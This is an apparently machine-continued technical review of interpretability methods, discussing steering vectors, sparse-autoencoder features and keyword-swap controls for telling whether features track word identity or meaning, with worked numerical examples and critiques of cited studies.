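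The paper contains no control with random or unrelated keywords, so we don't know how many features an arbitrary word list would recall, or how well the best of them would steer after the judge ranked them. The ReasonScore comparison suggests this matters, because roughly three in ten features from a different selection method also counted as controlling a strategy. Running the second stage on randomly chosen features would show how much of the success comes from the keywords and how much from picking the best of many candidates.

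### Subtracting activations on contrasting prompts

A different way to build a steering vector is to average the model's activations over prompts that call for the desired output, and subtract the average over prompts that call for something else:

v = mean of h(x⁺) − mean of h(x⁻)

Here h(x) is the residual-stream vector at a chosen layer and position. Whatever the two sets of prompts share tends to cancel, and consistent differences remain, including differences in wording.

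*AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) explicitly aims to replace one word with another. Its vectors make a model write "bank", for example, where it would have written "treasury". A positive prompt asks the model to guess a word from the clues "money, finance, teller, account", and a negative prompt gives "money, finance, bonds, reserve". GPT-4o writes 500 such prompt pairs for each pair of words. Filters then remove prompt pairs that contain either answer, a variant of it or a near-synonym, along with those that are unbalanced or too similar to others, leaving about 130.

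The filters keep "bank" out of the prompts, but word identity still enters the vector in two ways. First, the activations come from the last token of the prompt, which in the published examples belongs to a clue. As the previous section explained, the current token makes up a large part of an activation, so the difference between "account" and "reserve" goes into the vector. Averaging over many lists dilutes this difference, although clues such as "teller" probably recur. Second, the model is about to guess "bank" in one case and "treasury" in the other, and the activation includes information about the likely next word.

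One filter may even favour differences in wording. It trains a classifier on the model's activations and drops pairs that the classifier can't separate well enough. If certain clues occur only in the positive lists, the classifier can succeed by recognising them.

Wang, Cowley and colleagues compared their vectors with an identity-only baseline, which is the target word's input embedding minus the source word's, scaled to the same length. They added both kinds of vector to the same layer of Llama-3.1-8B, and a language model scored how far the output had shifted towards the target, from 0 to 2. On sentences that already called for the target word, their vectors averaged 1.28 and the embedding vectors 0.43. The embedding vectors also damaged the text more, raising its perplexity (how unlikely the model finds the text) by 2.17, compared with 0.19 for their own vectors.

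In one example, the model was given "The government moved public reserves to the" to continue. The embedding vector produced "bank of the river, away from the rising flood", while the vector from the clues produced "bank for safekeeping". An input embedding is the same for both senses of "bank", so it could easily lead to the wrong one. But the clue vector might not contain the financial sense either. If it only raised the score of "bank" and changed nothing else, the words "public reserves" would still make a financial continuation likely.

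The baseline is also weak, because an input embedding may not represent the same thing at layer 11, where Wang, Cowley and colleagues added it. They tried other layers and strengths for it without success. A fairer baseline would use the difference between layer-11 activations for the bare words "bank" and "treasury", which represents word identity in a form the layer normally receives.

They also averaged the vectors for five source words, such as "lender" and "brokerage", and tested the averaged vector on sentences that called for a related word not included in the average. The average score was 0.59, compared with 0.23 on unrelated sentences. They suggest that related meanings share part of the model's internal space. But a vector that simply promotes "bank" could also replace a new source word in a financial sentence, because "bank" is already a plausible next word there.

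The last experiment is harder to explain by word replacement. Wang, Cowley and colleagues built a vector from clues for "honest" and subtracted clues for "sycophantic", "hedge" and "sidestep". They switched off the near-synonym filter because it removed clues such as "truthful". When users made leading claims, the vector raised the judge's score for honest answers from 0.39 to 1.54. A vector made from multiple-choice examples of the behaviour reached 1.24. So a vector made from word lists apparently changed how the model answered, not just how often it wrote "honest". The researchers describe these results as preliminary.

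### Reading a finished vector through an SAE

Running a steering vector through an SAE's encoder, the obvious way to find which features make it up and whether they track words, can give misleading results. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) showed why in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, using Gemma 2 2B and a vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction.

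The encoder computes W_enc v + b_enc before applying its activation function. Training fits b_enc to ordinary activations, which are much longer vectors than a difference between two averages. When v is short, b_enc largely determines the result. Mayne and colleagues compared the corrigibility vector with a vector of zeros, which contains nothing to decompose. The same feature had the highest activation for both (95.04 and 89.06), and four of the top five features were the same.

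Making the vector longer does not solve this. Ordinary activations contain a large component that is present regardless of the text, and b_enc compensates for it. Subtracting one average activation from another removes that component, and scaling the difference does not restore it.

An SAE also cannot show a feature's negative contribution to the vector, because its activations are never negative. Suppose a feature's average activation is 2 on the positive prompts and 7 on the negative ones. It contributes −5 to the vector, but the SAE outputs zero. In the corrigibility experiment, 51.2% of the features that fired on either set of prompts fired more strongly on the negative set. A search for keyword features could therefore miss many of those from the negative prompts, such as a feature for the word "bonds" in the "treasury" to "bank" example.

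A negative amount can also make an unrelated feature appear. In the corrigibility experiment, one feature fired strongly on the negative prompts, and its direction was nearly opposite to a second feature's (cosine similarity −0.82). The second feature rarely fired on any of the prompts, but the SAE's decomposition of the vector still included it.

Mayne and colleagues proposed running the SAE on each prompt's activations first and subtracting afterwards:

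Δzᵢ = mean of zᵢ(x⁺) − mean of zᵢ(x⁻)

The SAE then receives only the kind of input it was trained on, and the differences Δzᵢ can be negative. They left testing this to later work. The sum of Δzᵢ fᵢ will differ from v because the SAE reconstructs both sets of activations imperfectly. One would therefore have to steer with the sum and check that it has the same effect as v before using its features to explain v.

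## Swapping keywords for unrelated tokens, and what a collapse shows

Researchers can check how much a steering vector depends on its keywords by replacing them with unrelated words and rebuilding the vector. If the new vector steers towards the original concept no better than a random vector does, the effect has collapsed. A collapse doesn't show whether the original vector carried the concept's meaning or tracked only particular tokens, because the replacement words differ from the keywords in both meaning and identity.

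### How to run the swap

1. Choose replacement words that match the keywords in frequency, number of tokens and part of speech, but have no connection with the concept.
2. Rebuild the vector with the same texts, layer, thresholds and selection rule.
3. Scale the new vector to the length of the original.
4. Set the steering strength by the same rule as before.
5. Score the output in the same way, on the same test prompts.
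6. Repeat steps 1 to 5 with many sets of replacement words.
7. Put random vectors of the same length through steps 4 and 5.

The matching in step 1 matters because a word list can fail for reasons other than its meaning. Most single-token features in GPT-2 Small correspond to mid-frequency words, so a list of very rare words might match few features. A word that the model splits into two tokens has no single score in the logit lens. Extra tokens also make a prompt longer, so Wang, Cowley and colleagues dropped pairs of clue lists that differed by more than two tokens to keep length from distinguishing them. Replacing a verb with a noun makes the text ungrammatical, and the activations will partly reflect the errors.

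The replacements should also be about as closely related to each other as the keywords were, because a filter like Fang and colleagues' requires one feature to promote at least two of the listed words. Two colour words would be a fair replacement for "initial" and "previous", because one feature could plausibly promote both. Hardly any feature would promote both "wooden" and "annual", so a list with that pair would fail because the words are unrelated to each other.

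Step 2 reuses the original texts because new texts can change a vector even when the keywords stay the same. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) computed each concept's vector as the difference between average activations on stories that express the concept and stories that express its opposite. Two vectors for the same concept, computed from different stories, had a cosine similarity of 0.39 to 0.47 (depending on the model) with 8 stories per side, and 0.91 to 0.93 with 128.

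Even when the new vector is scaled to the same length as the original, the two can disrupt the output to different degrees, so the new vector's strength also needs to be tuned separately. Fang and colleagues' rule of lowering the strength until the output stops repeating would work here. Reporting results at both the original and the retuned strength shows whether the conclusion depends on the strength chosen.

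A single replacement set might do badly by luck, but repeating the swap gives a distribution to compare the original with. If the keywords were no better than any other matched set, they would rank first 1 time in 20 against 19 replacement sets, and 1 time in 100 against 99.

The test needs the random vectors because any large enough push changes what a model writes. Scherbakov and colleagues tested this on prompts with suffixes designed to make Qwen3-8B comply with harmful requests. An automatic evaluator gave the responses an average harmfulness score of 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. Steering towards safety concepts lowered the score to 0.08. Random directions of the same length lowered it to 0.38, a third of the drop from safety steering. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction shifted the measured behaviour by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at another.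 A collapse therefore means a fall to the level of the random vectors, which may not be zero.

One random vector is also not enough for a control, as *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* acknowledges about its own. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses five, each the same length as the steering vector, and reports the spread. One standardised steering effect averaged 4.94 and ranged from 4.84 to 5.06 across the five comparisons, so the choice of random vector hardly mattered there.

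### Where to make the swap

Keywords can appear in the list used to select a feature, the prompts used to extract a vector, the prompts used to test it, or the list used to score the output. Swapping them tests something different in each case.

With a single SAE feature, a new selection list does not alter the vector, because the decoder directions are already fixed. The list can only select the same feature again or a different one. A list of musical instruments will probably select a feature related to music, which we would not expect to make a model backtrack. The resulting collapse is useful evidence that the list guided the search, but it is weak evidence about what the original feature represents.

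Swapping words in the extraction prompts changes the vector. Few published studies have run an unrelated-word control on SAE steering, and Fang and colleagues' alternative keywords were all related to the original concept. The closest published control is by Scherbakov and colleagues, who built their vectors from stories rather than from an SAE. They chose ten pairs of opposing concepts, such as self-preservation and selflessness, with 200 English stories on each side. For each pair, they found the 30 words most typical of each side, replaced every occurrence with a random choice from ten general nouns, such as "thing", "place" and "matter", and rebuilt the vector. As a control, they replaced 60 other words in the same way.

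At layer 21 of Qwen3-8B, eight of the ten new vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.94 to 0.98 with the original. The other two were universalism, at 0.91, and "utilitarian push", at 0.78. Replacing the control words left all ten at 0.98 or higher. Scherbakov and colleagues take this to suggest that the vectors capture the underlying concept and not only its typical vocabulary.

The result shows that most of these vectors do not depend on a short list of words, but the stories differ in far more than 60 words. Scherbakov and colleagues also trained a simple classifier using only which words and word pairs each story contained. For the median pair of concepts, it ranked a story from one side above a story from the other 98.6% of the time, and 98.4% after they removed the 107 most common function words. Running the same classifier on the masked stories would show how much information about word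 choice was left. If it still separated the two sides almost perfectly, a vector made entirely of word differences could have survived the masking.

The control words were probably too rare for a fair comparison. They had to appear in only five stories, while many of the typical words appeared in dozens, so the control would have changed less of the text. Scherbakov and colleagues also compared only the directions of the masked vectors and did not steer with them. At a cosine similarity of 0.96, the part of the masked vector at right angles to the original is still 28% of the masked vector's length, and only steering could show whether that part matters.

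Wang, Cowley and colleagues kept their steering vectors fixed and varied the test prompts. The average score was 1.28 out of 2 on sentences that already called for the target word, 0.66 on sentences that called for the source word ("treasury" when the target was "bank"), and 0.18 on unrelated sentences, such as "She booked a routine vaccine appointment at the local". They conclude that the vector acts only within the target's conceptual neighbourhood.

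A vector that adds a fixed amount to one token's score would produce the same pattern. Suppose the vector raises the score of "bank" by 3 everywhere (the numbers are invented). If "bank" is 1 point behind "treasury" in a sentence about public reserves, it will now come first. If it is 8 points behind "clinic" in a sentence about vaccines, it will stay behind and the output won't visibly change. Whether the boost is large enough depends on the context, even though the vector contains no information about context.

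When steering is scored by counting keywords, a vector that only promotes those words will look like a success. Scherbakov and colleagues counted the 20 words most typical of each concept in Qwen3-8B's output and also had a judge model rate the steering. The typical words made up 1.87% of the output without steering, 2.83% at a medium strength and 3.99% at the highest. From the medium to the highest strength, the judge's score barely changed, from 1.33 to 1.35 out of 2. This may be partly because the judge's score also depends on fluency, which strong steering can damage. Across concepts, the increase in typical words had a rank correlation of only 0.36 with the judge's score.

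A vector that steers towards the concept should barely change the count of unrelated words, whether it works through tokens or meaning. If the count does change, steering has probably affected word use in general, for example by making the text more repetitive. Counting synonyms not used to build the vector is more informative, because a vector that promotes only the original tokens would not raise that count.

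Changing the selection list and the scorer's list together tests whether the selection method works for other words. If both lists consist of musical instruments, a good method should find a vector that makes the model write about instruments, and the score should stay high. A high score here would not show that the original effect survived the swap.

### Why both hypotheses predict a collapse

Suppose a vector makes a model backtrack. The identity hypothesis is that the vector depends on particular tokens, such as "previous". The meaning hypothesis is that it depends on what those tokens mean. Keeping or changing token identity and meaning separately gives four cases.

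| | Same tokens | Different tokens |
|---|---|---|
| **Same meaning** | Original keywords. Both hypotheses predict the effect. | Synonyms, paraphrases or translations. Identity predicts a collapse; meaning predicts that the effect remains. |
| **Different meaning** | The same tokens in a new context, or with their answer labels reassigned. Identity predicts that the effect remains; meaning predicts a collapse. | Unrelated words. Both hypotheses predict a collapse. |

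The two hypotheses predict different results only in the top-right and bottom-left cells. An unrelated-token swap compares the top-left and bottom-right cells, where both hypotheses predict the same results.

Bayes' rule expresses the same point in numbers:

odds after the result = odds before × P(result | meaning) / P(result | identity)

Suppose the effect has a 95% chance of collapsing with unrelated words under either hypothesis. The ratio of the two probabilities is then 1, so a collapse doesn't change the odds. With synonyms, the chance of a collapse might be 10% if the vector depends on meaning and 90% if it depends on identity. A collapse would then change even odds to 9 to 1 in favour of identity. These probabilities are invented, but the ratio for unrelated words will be close to 1 for any vector that depends on the meaning or identity of its keywords.

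A collapse does rule out some other explanations. If the effect came from pushing the activations hard in any direction, from a judge that favours any steered text, or from choosing the best of many candidates, unrelated words should produce it too. We therefore learn more from the swap when the effect survives, because survival means that the choice of keywords did not cause it, which counts against both hypotheses as explanations.

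Excluding features that respond to almost anything is useful because they can look like token features in other tests. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examines GPT-2 SAE features on words with more than one meaning. In each layer, 18 to 32% of the active features did not distinguish between senses of the same word, which is what the identity hypothesis predicts in the bottom-left cell. One of these features fired about equally strongly on both senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "dance", and was active on 47.5% of all inputs.

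The paper concludes that this feature encodes the form of words. But a feature that fires on so many words cannot identify any one of them, and it probably represents something more general. It would still fire if the token stayed the same and the meaning changed, but it would also fire on many unrelated words. A feature for one token would fire in the first case but not on unrelated words.

### Measuring how much of the effect synonyms keep

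To separate identity from meaning, one can rebuild the vector from synonyms as well and compare all three scores. Suppose steering with the original vector produces the behaviour in 80% of cases, a score of 0.80. With unrelated words the score is 0.12, close to the 0.10 that random vectors reach. The retention ratio is the share of the keyword-dependent effect that remains with synonyms:

retention = (synonym − unrelated) / (original − unrelated)

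All these scores are invented. If the synonym vector scores 0.74, then

retention = (0.74 − 0.12) / (0.80 − 0.12) = 0.91

and if it scores 0.15, then

retention = (0.15 − 0.12) / (0.80 − 0.12) = 0.04

The unrelated swap produced exactly the same collapse in both cases. A retention of 0.91 means that most of the effect did not depend on the original tokens, as the meaning hypothesis predicts, while a retention of 0.04 means that almost all of it did.

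*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) uses a similar comparison for the activity of SAE features. When a feature fires on a text, the paper measures how often it still fires on a paraphrase, then subtracts how often it fires on a paraphrase of a different text. This serves the same purpose as subtracting the unrelated score, because without it a feature that fires on everything would appear to follow meaning perfectly. The comparison only covers what makes a feature fire, so a steering test still needs scores for the output.

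The ratio is only reliable if the unrelated swap lowers the score by a lot. If the errors in the three scores are independent and each has a standard error of s, the standard error of the retention R is approximately

s × √(1 + R² + (1 − R)²) / (original − unrelated)

With s = 0.03, this gives a standard error of about 0.06 for the example with a retention of 0.91. If the original scored 0.30, the synonyms 0.26 and the unrelated words 0.22, the retention would be 0.50 with a standard error of about 0.46, which would be compatible with almost any answer.

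A precisely measured value in the middle, such as 0.5, has several possible explanations. The vector may depend partly on tokens and partly on meaning. The synonyms may be poor, as with "earlier" and "former", which overlap in meaning but do not fit the same sentences. Or the lists may fall into two groups, since five synonym lists with a retention near 1 and five near 0 would also average 0.5. This is likely with single SAE features, because each list either yields a suitable feature or doesn't. Plotting the result for each list would reveal it.

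Even a good paraphrase changes some of the model's internal activity. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) compared the SAE features active in Gemma-3-27B on a sentence and on its paraphrase in the same language. On average, the features active on both made up 63% of those active on either. If the two sets are of equal size, each shares about 77% of its features with the other. So a vector that combines many features could lose some of its effect even under a perfect paraphrase.

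A more practical way to interpret a middle value is to run the same synonym lists on vectors that are better understood. A single-token feature, such as the one for "triangle" in GPT-2 Small, should have a retention near 0, while a feature that fires on the same idea in several scripts should have a much higher one. If the multi-script feature reaches only 0.6 with a particular type of paraphrase, 0.5 for the vector under test is close to the most one could expect.

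High retention can also be misleading. If the synonyms select the same SAE feature as the original keywords, retention is exactly 1 because the vector has not changed. A feature that only promotes a cluster of related words could have high retention too, unless the paraphrases avoid the usual words altogether.

The swap must also replace words that the feature depends on. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examines features for people's names in a task where the model has to complete a sentence with the correct name. As a robustness test, the study replaced the places and objects in the sentences with what it calls synonyms, including "harbor", "museum" and "coin". Removing a feature then lowered the correct name's advantage by 0.79 logits on average, compared with 0.89 with the original words. The effect survived, but the test kept the same names, so it can't show whether the features depend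 on name tokens. The correct name's advantage was already smaller with the new words before any feature was removed (3.47 instead of 3.73), which may account for some of the difference.

### When a collapse comes from something else

The score can fall after a swap because the new vector has broken the model's output. *SAE-SSV* (2025) reports this kind of failure separately for sentiment steering in Llama-3.1-8B. Its full method succeeded in 63.2% of cases and produced disordered text in 13.3%. A version trained without a term that protects fluency succeeded in 28.6% and produced disordered text in 43.3%. Counting only the orderly text, the success rates are 73% and 50%, which narrows the gap between the two versions by about a third.

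*CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2026) reports a control with a much larger fall. The CorrSteer method runs a model on a set of questions and measures how each SAE feature's activation on the generated tokens correlates with correct answers. It then selects the most positively correlated feature in each layer and adds its decoder direction during generation, scaled by the feature's average activation on correct answers. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, this raised Gemma-2 2B's accuracy from 52.21% to 55.48%.

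When they chose the same number of features at random, accuracy was 6.29%. When they instead shuffled the correct/incorrect labels on the answers before selecting features, accuracy was 6.24%. They describe both results as near chance and conclude that selection by correlation is essential.

But MMLU questions have four options, so random guessing would score 25%. The unsteered model scored 52.21%, and a random vector with no effect would not have changed that score. The steered model's score of 6% suggests that it usually failed to give a valid answer. If its valid answers were random guesses, only about a quarter of its answers were valid. If they were as accurate as the unsteered model's, only about one in nine was valid.

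The control shows that adding arbitrary features with this procedure does damage that the selected features avoid. It doesn't establish whether the selected features carry knowledge that random features lack. Testing that would require either adding the random features at a strength where the model still answers, or forcing the model to choose between A, B, C and D.

Cho, Wu and Koshiyama forced that choice on the unsteered model. In one run, this alone raised accuracy from 52.23% to 55.39%, while CorrSteer without the restriction reached 56.32%. Making the model answer in the right format was therefore enough to produce about three-quarters of the gain. To test whether format explained the improvement, they removed features labelled as structural, such as those for punctuation and code, and steered with the rest, which had labels such as medicine and mathematics. This kept 89% of the average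 gain, which is evidence that format was not the only cause, although a feature labelled "medicine" could still make the model more likely to answer with a letter.

The filter also caused a problem in the shuffled-label control, because only layer 1 had a feature that passed it, with a correlation of 0.038. The real method steered with a feature in every layer, so the two conditions differed in the number of features as well as in how they were chosen. It is surprising that steering with this one feature lowered accuracy so much, because steering with the single best feature from the real labels left accuracy at 52.99%.

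A search with an unrelated word list may also find no feature that passes the filter. There is then no vector to test, and recording a steering score of zero would count a failed search as a collapse. It is better to report how often the search finds a feature for each list, and then how well those features steer.

A difference between average activations can also get much shorter when the swap removes what distinguished the two sets of prompts. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the original vector has a length of 10 and the new one a length of 2. At the same value of α, the new vector shifts the activations only a fifth as far, and its effect may disappear for that reason. Rescaling the new vector fixes this, but if the vector is mostly noise, rescaling only amplifies the noise. The length before rescaling should therefore be reported.

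Steering too strongly can also cause a collapse. Cho, Wu and Koshiyama varied the strength of their vectors for refusing harmful requests on HarmBench, a safety test. The refusal rate was 46.4% without steering, 60.4% at the normal strength and 7.5% at twice that strength. Someone who tested only the doubled strength would think the vector made the model less safe. MMLU accuracy fell only to 49.89%, which would not have revealed the breakdown, so checks for broken output have to use the same task as the steering test.

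### When the effect survives for the wrong reason

A later selection step, such as the second stage of SAE-Steering, can rescue a bad word list. Suppose that 5% of arbitrary features could steer a model towards backtracking, and that an unrelated list recalls 40 features. The chance that at least one of them works is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 0.87

With these invented numbers, the unrelated list would nearly always produce a successful vector because of the ranking step, so the result would not show whether the keywords had helped. To measure their contribution, one could compare the average candidate from each list before ranking, or a random candidate from each. Both lists should also have the same number of candidates, since the best of 40 will usually beat the best of 5.

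An oversized control can produce a similar result, as happened in *Editing the Goal*. Perales Valdes and Garg (2026) ran simulations with π0.5, a model that controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction. In one scene, the instruction was to pick up the bowl on the stove, and another bowl stood on a wooden cabinet. They left the instruction unchanged but edited the SAE features at the word "stove". They set the 16 features most selective for that word to zero and the 16 most selective for "wooden cabinet" to their usual values. They then counted how often the robot took the other bowl and put it in the right place.

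For the control, they replaced the 16 new features with random ones set to the same values. They used BatchTopK SAEs, which limit the average number of active features, and Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested groups of features so that the smaller groups learn broader patterns. The table gives results for edits at layer 0, with 20 attempts per edit and three random draws per control.

| Original goal → new goal | SAE | Chosen features | Random features |
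|---|---|---|---|
| Stove → cabinet | BatchTopK | 20 | 0 |
| Ketchup → barbecue sauce | BatchTopK | 20 | 0–1 |
| Cream cheese → soup | BatchTopK | 19 | 5–14 |
| Stove → cabinet | Matryoshka | 8 | 0–5 |
| Cream cheese → soup | Matryoshka | 13 | 11–13 |
| Butter → tomato sauce | Matryoshka | 10 | 10–17 |

With the BatchTopK SAE, the chosen features were clearly better than random ones, though the margin was smaller for cream cheese. With the Matryoshka SAE, random features sometimes did as well or better. One might conclude from the butter and tomato sauce results alone that it doesn't matter which features one swaps.

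However, the random edits in the Matryoshka SAE were much too large. Their median size at layer 0 was 16 to 54 times that of the change from replacing the word. Giving random features the same activation values did not make the edits the same size. It is not clear why such large edits so often led the robot to the new goal. They may have erased the original word, and the robot then took whichever object it tended to prefer. Counting how often the robot chose the tomato sauce in the same scene without an instruction would test this.

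Perales Valdes and Garg used a better-matched control for another method, which adds the average difference between the activations for the two goal words. At twice its natural size, this vector redirected the robot in 8 to 10 of 10 attempts, while random vectors of the same length never did.

Even the clear BatchTopK results don't distinguish word identity from meaning. "Stove" and "wooden cabinet" are different tokens and refer to different places, so both hypotheses predict that swapping their features will change the goal. Layer 0 is also only one block after the embedding, where token identity is especially prominent. A more informative test would take features from an instruction that says "cooker" and insert them at the word "cabinet" in an instruction to pick up the bowl there. If the robot went to the stove as often as it did with features from the word "stove", the effect would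 not depend on that token.

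## Testing what makes a feature fire

If a feature tracks a meaning, it should fire on new wordings of that meaning and not fire when the usual words appear without that meaning. Researchers test this by editing or rewriting text and measuring the feature's activation on the new version. Ma and colleagues ran such tests on over a thousand features that seem to track reasoning.

Under one proposed standard, a feature is a genuine reasoning feature only if it meets three criteria. It must fire reliably on text that involves reasoning and much less on other text (reasoning specificity). It must not fire on other text just because that text contains phrases such as "therefore" or "let us consider" (non-spurious correlation). Its activation must also stay stable when a paraphrase changes the vocabulary and style but keeps the reasoning (semantic invariance). Testing the second criterion involves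 keeping the tokens and changing the meaning, while testing the third involves changing the tokens and keeping the meaning, so the two tests together can separate the identity and meaning hypotheses.

### Selecting features that respond to reasoning text

Ma and colleagues sampled 1,000 texts with written-out reasoning and 1,000 texts from the Pile, a large collection of general text, and cut them to 64 tokens. They ran everything with two sources of reasoning text: s1K-1.1, which consists of difficult mathematics problems, and General Inquiry, which has questions on many subjects. For each text, they recorded a feature's highest activation at any token. They then compared the two groups using Cohen's d:

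d = (mean on reasoning text − mean on other text) / pooled standard deviation

Cohen's d is the difference between the two groups' mean activations, divided by the typical spread within a group. If both groups followed bell curves with the same spread, a random reasoning text would have a higher activation than a random text from the other group 71% of the time at d = 0.8 and 56% of the time at d = 0.2.

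They kept the 100 features with the highest d in each configuration (a combination of model, layer and reasoning source). The main experiment covers 14 configurations from middle-to-late layers of Gemma-3-12B, Gemma-3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The average d of the selected features ranged from 0.68 to 1.04 across configurations.

This step checks only the first criterion, and the two groups of texts also differ in topic and style. In the Gemma 3 models, the two reasoning sources shared only 11 to 32 of their top 100 features. A general reasoning feature would probably appear on both lists, so many of the selected features were specific to one source.

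### Inserting a feature's top tokens into other text

To test the second criterion, Ma and colleagues ranked tokens by how strongly each feature fired on them in the reasoning text. They then inserted top-ranked tokens into texts from the Pile and measured the feature's activation again. They tried eight insertion strategies, some of which added three tokens at the start of the text, scattered them through it or replaced random words with them. Others inserted common sequences of two or three tokens, or inserted a token along with the words that usually come before it. They tested each strategy on 500 texts with the insertion and 500 without, and classified the feature using the strategy with the largest d.

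| Largest d from any strategy | Class | Share of the top 100 features, by configuration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | Token-driven | 23–66% |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | Partially token-driven | 6–16% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | Weakly token-driven | 14–25% |
| Below 0.2, or not significant | Context-dependent | 10–55% |

Ma and colleagues report that 45% to 90% of features responded to the inserted tokens, counting effects as small as 0.2. On average, 44% of features showed a large effect.

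The results also varied by model. In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, 43% to 56% of features responded, but only 1% to 8% showed a large effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, 67% to 83% responded, and 26% to 37% showed a large effect. Ma and colleagues used a different set of SAEs for each model family, so the SAEs could explain part of the difference.

The average effect sizes are more informative than the classes because they allow a comparison with the effect of real reasoning text. In 8 of the 14 configurations, the inserted tokens had a larger average effect than reasoning text. In layer 27 of Gemma-3-4B, with the mathematics problems, the averages were 1.47 for inserted tokens and 0.89 for reasoning text. In layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B, they were 0.54 for inserted tokens and 0.84 for reasoning text. The comparison somewhat favours the tokens because each feature's injection score is the best of eight.

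### Why a response to tokens is not enough

The experiment shows that a few tokens are often enough to raise a feature's activation, but not that the activation is independent of context. If "mortgage", "loan" and "deposit" are inserted into a text about gardening, a detector for those words would fire, but so would a feature that tracks finance, because the words still have their usual meanings. The test works better for a word like "therefore", which is not reasoning by itself. It is less clear when tokens are inserted together with their surrounding words, since a phrase such as "wait, let me check that again" expresses a change of course.

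Comparing a feature's activation on the same token in reasoning text and in other text could show whether context matters. Ma and colleagues report something close to this for layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B. The average activation was 416.5 on unedited Pile text, 549.8 after tokens were inserted and 558.3 on reasoning text, so the inserted tokens closed 94% of the gap. But a few features with very large activations dominate these averages. The medians were 26.2, 68.5 and 144.2, so by this measure the tokens closed only 36% of the gap. For a typical feature in this layer, reasoning text contained something that the inserted tokens did not supply.

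Using the strongest of eight strategies also raises the number of features that count as token-driven, because each feature has eight chances to show a real response, and a response to one unusual arrangement of tokens is enough. Random noise doesn't explain the increase. With 500 texts per group, the standard error of d is about 0.06, so a feature that responded to none of the strategies would reach 0.2 by chance less than 1% of the time. Choosing one strategy in advance would avoid the increase.

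In the same layer, placing the tokens at the start of the text was the most effective strategy for about 70% of features. The tokens have almost no context there, unlike in their usual position in a chain of reasoning. None of the eight strategies inserts random tokens, so we can't tell how much of the effect comes from putting any out-of-place words at the start.

### Writing counterexamples with a language model

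Ma and colleagues then examined up to 20 context-dependent features per configuration. They gave Gemini 3 Pro the tokens and reasoning texts that activated each feature most, and it proposed a hypothesis about what the feature detects. Gemini then wrote five texts that fit the hypothesis but contained no reasoning, and five paraphrases of the reasoning texts that were meant to keep the reasoning but avoid the hypothesized pattern.

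A text without reasoning counted as a false positive only if its activation exceeded 50% of the feature's highest activation on the reasoning texts. A paraphrase counted as a false negative only if its activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. The process stopped once it had found three counterexamples of each kind, or after ten rounds. Gemini then made the final classification from all the evidence.

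One feature in Gemma-3-4B fired on a text about multiplying 63 by 4 and then by 100. Gemini's hypothesis was that the feature detects words for handling parts one at a time, such as "separately" and "individually". Consistent with this, the feature fired on instructions for packing china that used both words, but not on a reworded passage about shortcuts in multiplication.

Ma and colleagues tested a sample of 248 of the 364 context-dependent features from the main experiment this way, and none met the definition of a genuine reasoning feature. Gemini labeled 236 of the 248 classifications high-confidence. The researchers also tested 126 features from the three additional models and from other ways of ranking features, and none of those met the definition either.

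### What the counterexamples show

A single counterexample shows that a feature doesn't meet a strict definition, but it doesn't show how often the feature is wrong. Suppose a feature misfires on 10% of the texts written to fool it (again an invented number). If three misfires in 50 attempts count as failure, the feature has an 89% chance of failing, even though it is usually right.

Of 153 features, about three-quarters failed much faster than that, reaching three false positives and three false negatives within two rounds, or at most ten attempts of each kind. At least 30% of the attempts against these features succeeded. The attempts used deliberately misleading texts, so the error rate on ordinary text could be much lower.

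Some of the published counterexamples are also debatable. One false positive begins with "First, I need to determine if the car tires are properly inflated" and goes on to plan how to check them. Gemini classified this as text without reasoning, but many people would call planning a kind of reasoning. The paraphrases can have the opposite problem. In one original, the writer says they need to consider where ethical issues can arise in AI development and should start with the training data. The paraphrase states only that ethical risks are most prominent during data collection. It keeps the topic but drops the act of working through the question, so a feature that tracked this act should not fire on the paraphrase.

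The 248 features failed as reasoning features, but that alone doesn't make them word detectors. Gemini described one feature as detecting someone who states their own next steps, whether the task is arithmetic or assembling a bookshelf. If that description is accurate, the feature doesn't track any single token and may track a meaning, though "reasoning" would still be the wrong label for it.

Ma and colleagues limit their conclusions to individual features selected by comparing activations on reasoning text and other text. They note that reasoning could be spread over many features, and that a single feature could respond to both a cue word and some aspect of reasoning. They recommend treating a difference in activation as a hypothesis to test rather than as a finding.

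The short texts also limit the conclusions. Backtracking often involves a plan the writer made hundreds of tokens earlier. A 64-token passage may contain "wait" but not the plan, so a feature that fires only when both are present would have looked weak at the selection stage.

### The steering check

In a supplementary experiment, Ma and colleagues steered Gemma-3-12B at layer 22 with the three features that had the highest d on the mathematics problems. During generation, they added each feature's decoder direction, multiplied by twice the feature's highest activation on reasoning text.

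| Steering | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| Feature 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| Feature 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| Feature 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

Ma and colleagues describe these results as minimal changes or degradations, but a fall from 37.9% to 13.6% is large. With two of the features, the model scored below the 25% expected from random guessing on GPQA, probably because it often failed to give a valid answer, as in the CorrSteer controls. They tested only one strength, which was high, whereas Galichin and colleagues, and Fang and colleagues, adjusted the strength for their features and found improvements on similar problems. The check also has no random vectors for comparison, so it provides little evidence about what the three features represent. Ma and colleagues themselves say that steering performance is not a reliable sign of whether a feature encodes reasoning.

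### Measuring how often features miss reasoning without cue words

No direct replication seems to have appeared. In the closest follow-up, Wang and colleagues built on this work to test their SAE for averaged passages. They used the same model, Qwen3.5-9B-Base, and compared their SAE with two that reconstruct one token at a time, one of which is also trained to give neighbouring tokens similar features.

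One study searched each SAE for the best feature for each of five patterns, including backtracking, planning and causal explanation. It fixed the feature and the activation level that counts as detection, then tested the feature on new passages and on two kinds of rewrites. One kind removed the verbal cues but kept the reasoning, and the other kept the cues but removed the reasoning. This design gives error rates, which a search for a few counterexamples does not.

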